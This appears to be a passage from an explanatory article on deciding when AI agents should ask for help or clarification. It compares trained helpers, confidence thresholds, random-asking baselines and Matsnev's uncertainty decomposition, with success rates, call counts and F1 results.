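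For the first helper, Min and colleagues trained a model to estimate, from each state, the agent's chance of finishing the task, and set a threshold on that estimate. This worked well for deciding when the agent should give up on a task, but badly for choosing individual steps at which to get help. The stronger model would raise the chance of success just above the threshold, the weaker one would take over, and the chance would soon drop back below it, so control kept switching between the two without much progress. Hoque and colleagues had avoided a similar problem in robots by using a stricter threshold for handing control back.

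Min and colleagues' solution was to account for the help that the agent would need later. Each call for help costs r, and a success is worth 1. In essence, the helper should ask when:

extra chance of success > r × extra calls expected, including this one

Suppose help now would raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2, and r is 0.1. If the expected number of extra calls is 1.5, the total penalty is 0.15, so asking is worthwhile. If the expected number is three, the penalty is 0.3, and asking isn't worthwhile. The original asking rule doesn't account for this difference because it treats each decision separately.

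Training the helper took three steps:

1. The agent attempted 1,000 training tasks many times, with help arriving at random at rates from 0% to 100% of steps. Min and colleagues recorded which states followed which.
2. For a given r, an algorithm worked out from these records when the agent should ask and how many calls this would take. Each calculation took minutes and needed no new attempts, so the researchers could adjust r until the expected number of calls fitted the budget.
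3. Another language model learned to imitate the resulting decisions, so that it could make them in tasks outside the records.

The table shows success rates and the average number of calls for help per task. In the harder tasks, people gave ambiguous hints and objects could move. In the simpler ones, the agent only had to fetch an object and put it somewhere.

| Rule for asking | Harder: success | Harder: calls | Simpler: success | Simpler: calls |
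|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 | 35.0% | 0 |
| Random, 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| Random, 30% of steps | 50.0% | 2.9 | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| Threshold, lower rate | 42.5% | 1.0 | 32.5% | 0.6 |
| Threshold, higher rate | 42.5% | 1.8 | 57.5% | 3.2 |
| Trained helper, medium r | 62.5% | 1.0 | 60.0% | 1.6 |
| Always | 67.5% | 7.8 | 60.0% | 4.6 |

On the harder tasks, the trained helper achieved most of the benefit of constant help with about an eighth of the calls. But each success rate comes from 40 test tasks, so the difference between 62.5% and 42.5% is 25 successes against 17. The advantage also depended on the kind of help. When help meant an automated search through several possible actions, the trained helper succeeded on 45% of the harder tasks and random asking on 43%, a difference of about one task, with 1.4 calls each.

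The trained helper used far more information than the threshold. It learned from the recorded effects of asking for help in about 21,000 attempts, 21 per training task, with different amounts of help. The threshold used only an estimate of whether the agent would succeed. Both were separate from the model doing the task, so the experiment shows the value of planning several steps ahead, but not whether that planning should happen inside or outside the policy.

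The helper also needed examples from situations that a good plan would normally avoid. Min and colleagues trained one version on every recorded state and another only on the states that the best plan passed through. They then tested both on tasks where following the plan led to a state missing from the records. At medium r, the version trained on every recorded state succeeded on 49% of these tasks with 0.78 calls on average, while the other succeeded on 29% with 3.35 calls. If a coding agent used only perfect sessions to learn when to ask for help, it might similarly ask too often once something had gone wrong.

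Random asking beat the confidence rules in CoinRun and the threshold on Min and colleagues' harder tasks, and it was among the stronger methods in YRC-Bench. However, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues' learned asking module outperformed random requests in simulated homes. Any test of a new monitor should include random asking as a baseline, because a monitor that can't beat random requests at the same frequency isn't using its information well, even if it is much better than no help at all.

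### Scoring the request separately from the action

Random requests would be less useful for clarification than for help with a video game. A mentor can improve almost any move in a game, but a customer can only answer the questions a coding agent asks, so the agent first has to find out what is missing.

Some systems for coding agents use a separate component to decide when to ask for help. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) separates detecting gaps in the instructions from writing the code. *CONTRA* (2026) found more of the needed questions than coding agents that decided for themselves. These results favour a separate component, but adding one can also add computation, and an agent might find more gaps by itself if its builders made it reread the request to look for them. Both the agent and a separate component would also need access to the files, since Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues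 found that Claude Opus 4.6 missed most gaps when it could read only the request.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a smaller change that needs no second model. At each step, the agent rates, from 0 to 1, its confidence that the chosen action will help and its uncertainty about the request. An uncertainty of 0 means that the user has specified everything, and 1 means that critical details are missing. If this uncertainty reaches a threshold, a fixed rule replaces the agent's action with a request for clarification.

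A single confidence score doesn't show whether an agent is unsure how to carry out a request or unsure what the customer wants. An agent that can't tell which of forty similar shirts best fits a detailed description should look more carefully, but if the customer asked only for "a shirt", it should ask for details. In the date column example, the agent could be 95% confident that its code will run correctly and still give the request an uncertainty of 0.7 because the customer never specified a format.

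Matsnev's design falls between a policy and a monitor. The agent estimates its own uncertainty, but a separate rule determines whether it asks for help, so an operator can adjust the threshold as with a monitor. The method also works with commercial models whose providers don't reveal the probabilities or internal activations that many confidence monitors need. Its weakness is that it relies on the agent's own estimate, and language models tend to be overconfident.

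Matsnev compared this method with two others on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. In both of the others, the agent reported a single confidence score and could choose to ask for clarification. One of them, Uncertainty-Aware Memory, also kept earlier scores in the agent's history. Matsnev used an F1 score to measure how well each method asked when details were missing and didn't ask otherwise.

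Across five language models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, Matsnev's method had an average F1 score on the household tasks 73% higher than the simpler alternative's and 36% higher than Uncertainty-Aware Memory's. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.68 would count as 36%. The method came first with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks.

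The 36% figure is the better estimate of what the separate score adds, because Matsnev's method also keeps earlier scores in its history. Even this comparison combines two changes, a new prompt to consider whether the request is complete and a fixed rule that forces the agent to act on its answer. A version that reported both numbers but left the choice to the agent would separate their effects. Agents sometimes notice a problem and carry on anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in HiL-Bench. A fixed rule could correct that failure, but it can't help an agent that never notices the gap.

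Half of Matsnev's tasks were incomplete, compared with about 16% of the requests in Li and colleagues' financial dataset. An agent that asks for help on 80% of incomplete requests and 20% of complete ones would have an F1 score of 0.80 on the first mix but only 0.56 on the second. An operator whose users mostly send complete requests would therefore probably want a higher threshold for asking, even though the agent would miss more incomplete requests.
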